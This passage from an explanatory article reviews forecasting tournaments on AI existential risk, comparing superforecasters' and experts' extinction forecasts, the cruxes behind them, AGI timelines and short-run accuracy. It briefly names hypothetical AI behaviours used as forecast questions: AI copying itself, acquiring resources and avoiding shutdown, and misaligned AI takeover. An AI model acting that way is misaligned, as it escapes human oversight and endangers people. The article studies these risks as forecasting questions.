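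The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the gap. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most on average. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

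Arithmetic partly explains why the cruxes were so weak. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The groups also cared about different evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would agree on a theoretical solution by 2030. Such agreement would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics were more interested in demonstrations of harm. If AI killed people in two separate incidents, with more deaths in the second, their median would rise to 1.3%.

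FRI found substantial support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Like the superforecasters in the postmortem survey, the sceptics expected the danger to be spread over a much longer period than the concerned group did.

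The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most people this century, not only about whether it would kill everyone. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI, and FRI found that the arguments often led back to it. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of FRI's summary questioned whether this last difference extended beyond AI, which a project confined to AI could not settle. One asked whether the concerned group reasoned in the same way about other subjects.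 Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent favours the other side.

### The timeline gap in 2026

By spring 2026, the difference in AGI dates had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of LEAP (April 20 to May 11). FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

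Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because of that assumption, these years are earlier than the ones by which the forecasters thought AGI more likely than not. For example, someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

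As with the catastrophe forecasts, both the question and the people differ from the XPT's, so the change since 2022 does not measure how far any individual moved. LEAP did ask the same panellists more than once how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months.

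People who agree on timelines can still disagree about risk. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 already agreed about powerful AI by 2100, yet their final forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. But expecting AGI sooner could have raised the superforecasters' extinction forecasts even if they consider AGI no more dangerous than before. In the postmortem survey, their forecast of conditional risk tripled when the deadline for the disaster was 2200 instead of 2100, and an AGI built in 2047 would have 53 years to cause one this century. FRI's summary of the ninth LEAP wave does not show whether their extinction forecasts have risen.

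## Differences within the groups, and which forecasts deserve more weight

Forecasts differ far more within each group than the two medians, 0.38% and 3%, differ from each other. FRI has released the individual forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, which range from exactly zero to about 92%. Seven participants answered zero, six of them superforecasters. They may have thought extinction impossible or rounded down a very small number. Among everyone else, the middle 90% of forecasts run from about one in a million to 37%.

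The highest superforecaster forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Two of the 29 AI experts gave tiny probabilities, and the others' ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Some AI experts were therefore less worried than the median superforecaster. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers differed by a factor of about ten billion.

The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed with each other most, with forecasts for 2100 that mostly differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because people in a small field tend to read the same arguments. Experts from other fields are not a fully independent check on the AI experts either. One biology expert later recalled having little to contribute on AI and going along with what everyone else was predicting.

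### The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts

Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| AI causes, by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (29–30) | Top fifth of AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

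The top AI experts' extinction forecast was less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, and was also lower than the superforecasters' overall median. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is 2.62 percentage points overall, but 0.15 among the top scorers.

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Such participants also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions. If the same holds over decades, the lower forecasts deserve more weight.

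However, superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their colleagues think.

That objection does not explain why the less worried experts also scored better than the more worried ones. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others share their views. Someone who puts the risk at 40% and leans towards that number when guessing the two groups' medians will overshoot both by a wide margin, while someone who puts it at 0.01% can undershoot the experts' median by at most three percentage points. If the score measures misses in percentage points, it will favour low forecasts whether or not they are correct.

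The 0.24% is also one person's answer, the middle one of five. The answers of five people drawn at random from a larger group have a 1 in 16 chance of all falling on the same side of that group's median.

### Reasons to discount the experts

The most common objection is that the experts came disproportionately from the effective altruism movement. Forty-two percent had attended one of its meetups, but they may have gone only once, and the figure covers experts in every field, not just AI.

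A better test is to compare the AI experts with researchers recruited in another way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's expert forecasts were close to those in earlier surveys, which made him less concerned about selection bias. AI Impacts, for example, recruits from a list of published computer scientists. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI reaches human level. This suggests that the XPT experts' 3% was not due only to how they were recruited. But only 17% of those invited replied, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to do so.

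Knowledge and worry are hard to separate in any sample of AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, which would be a reason to favour a sample of experts who know the safety literature. But worried people may also be more likely to learn the arguments, in which case such a sample would be biased.

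Experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from non-anthropogenic causes such as asteroids. This is evidence against another suspicion, that experts overstate every small probability. Karger points out that history provides a rough frequency for such events, so the groups disagreed about risks for which they had to rely on judgement instead of data.

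Chance in who took part is unlikely to explain the whole gap either. For extinction from any cause, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of six, while the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for experts. However, these intervals do not account for bias in who volunteered, and chance could affect the median of the 29 AI experts more than that of all the experts pooled.

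The experts may also have stayed close to numbers they had just read. FRI's background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. But superforecasters read the same list and gave a median of 0.5% in the first round, so the list can explain the gap only if experts were much more suggestible. The list could also have held some forecasts down. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest sensible answer.

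### Asking for odds instead of percentages

A survey of the public gives a more serious reason to doubt both groups' numbers. FRI recruited several hundred people online and asked them for percentages. Their median forecasts were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

FRI then asked the same people for odds and showed them a list of events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

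The survey changed two things at once, so it does not show whether the odds format or the examples made the difference. When FRI removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, and picked a number that seemed to express that. Karger gives a similar example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was optimistic about the risk of AI extinction in an interview and put the chance at about 15%.

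Examples sometimes raise estimates instead of lowering them. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and her first guess was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered as the answer.

As of September 2024, FRI had not tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them than on the public, since most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker could completely change the results. The true risk may therefore lie outside the range of 0.38% to 3%, and Karger warns against assuming otherwise.

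### Reasons to discount the superforecasters

Several participants complained about the quality of the debate. One reported that only about a third of the team joined in, and that a teammate thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered someone giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

Others doubted that the superforecasters knew enough about AI. One superforecaster who took the risk seriously recalled that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as the latest round of hype and could not be persuaded to look closely enough to see why it might be different. But a participant from the other side thought most of the worried camp understood machine learning only superficially. These people felt they had lost an argument, so their recollections are better evidence that the discussion was poor than of which side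 it hurt.

More discussion might not have changed the forecasts much, since the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed theirs. However, FRI had chosen them for their low forecasts, and a less committed group might have shifted more.

A more serious problem is that, as Hadshar acknowledges, there is little evidence that the superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. But whether AI causes extinction depends partly on how governments respond, who would win a conflict and how weapons spread, and knowing how to train a language model is little help in predicting any of those.

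Not all good forecasters give low numbers, either. Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. This forecast is for takeover rather than extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that skill at forecasting leads to scepticism about AI risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed Samotsvety among several strong performers with higher AI risk estimates than the median superforecaster, but acknowledged that the list was short and that its members may have influenced one another.

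### Why so few people changed their minds

In the tournament's first round, the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points had fallen by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Even that much movement may owe little to persuasion. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) says the change is statistically significant by the usual test, but only if the forecasts are independent of each other, which is doubtful after months of discussion. News about AI safety during the tournament could also have reassured the experts. Overall, the paper reports "minimal convergence".

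The format made persuasion difficult. Participants typed comments to about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. Karger saw experts cite Ord's estimates and superforecasters answer that these were one philosopher's opinion, after which neither side could take the argument further.

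In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why months of discussion did not bring participants closer, as it should have if participants had weighed each other's evidence according to Bayes' rule. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because no outcome would soon embarrass them. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

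The pattern of extreme forecasts could also arise without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other forecasters' answers are stronger evidence, because FRI could check them against the actual answers. But a person can misjudge other forecasters without misjudging AI. Confirmation-seeking could equally explain why superforecasters kept their low forecasts.

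### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, reports the scores. Both groups underestimated progress on four questions about AI benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

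| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times the superforecasters' on all four questions. These four results should count for little more than a single result, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of the outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the full set would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is the product of the four ratios.

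These misses are good evidence that superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because rapid progress would also be expected if AI became powerful without doing great harm. Suppose such progress had a 25% chance of occurring if AI were going to cause extinction and a 10% chance if it were not. Observing it would then raise an extinction forecast of 0.38% to about 0.94%, which is still less than a third of the experts' figure.

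Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

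Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet the typical participant did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

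FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between that accuracy and forecasts of each long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. This also weakens the case for giving more weight to the best reciprocal scorers' forecasts. If they gave lower risk estimates because they were better forecasters in general, one would expect the participants who were most accurate on real events to give lower estimates too.

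Forecasting skill may still matter for predicting extinction despite the lack of correlation, because the short-run questions barely separated participants who were worried about AI from those who weren't. Before the results came in, Karger had found that the most worried third and the least worried third made similar short-run forecasts. Exponential growth looks much like no growth near the start, so people can agree about 2024 even if they disagree completely about 2100.

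### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and some of them divide the groups more sharply. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have assigned nine times as much probability to the outcome. The difference will be small if he does not, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

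The date of the first "advanced AI" system could be just as informative. The superforecasters' 90% range began in 2035 and the experts' in 2029, so a system that met the criteria in 2030 would be too early for the superforecasters' range but just inside the experts'. Other questions that resolve in 2030 cover US spending on computer research, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. These questions bear more directly than benchmark scores on the dispute over how much AI will change the world outside the laboratory.

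FRI will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast well over two years. The 2030 extinction question will be almost no help, because superforecasters and domain experts both thought extinction by then so unlikely that humanity's survival would fit either group's forecast.
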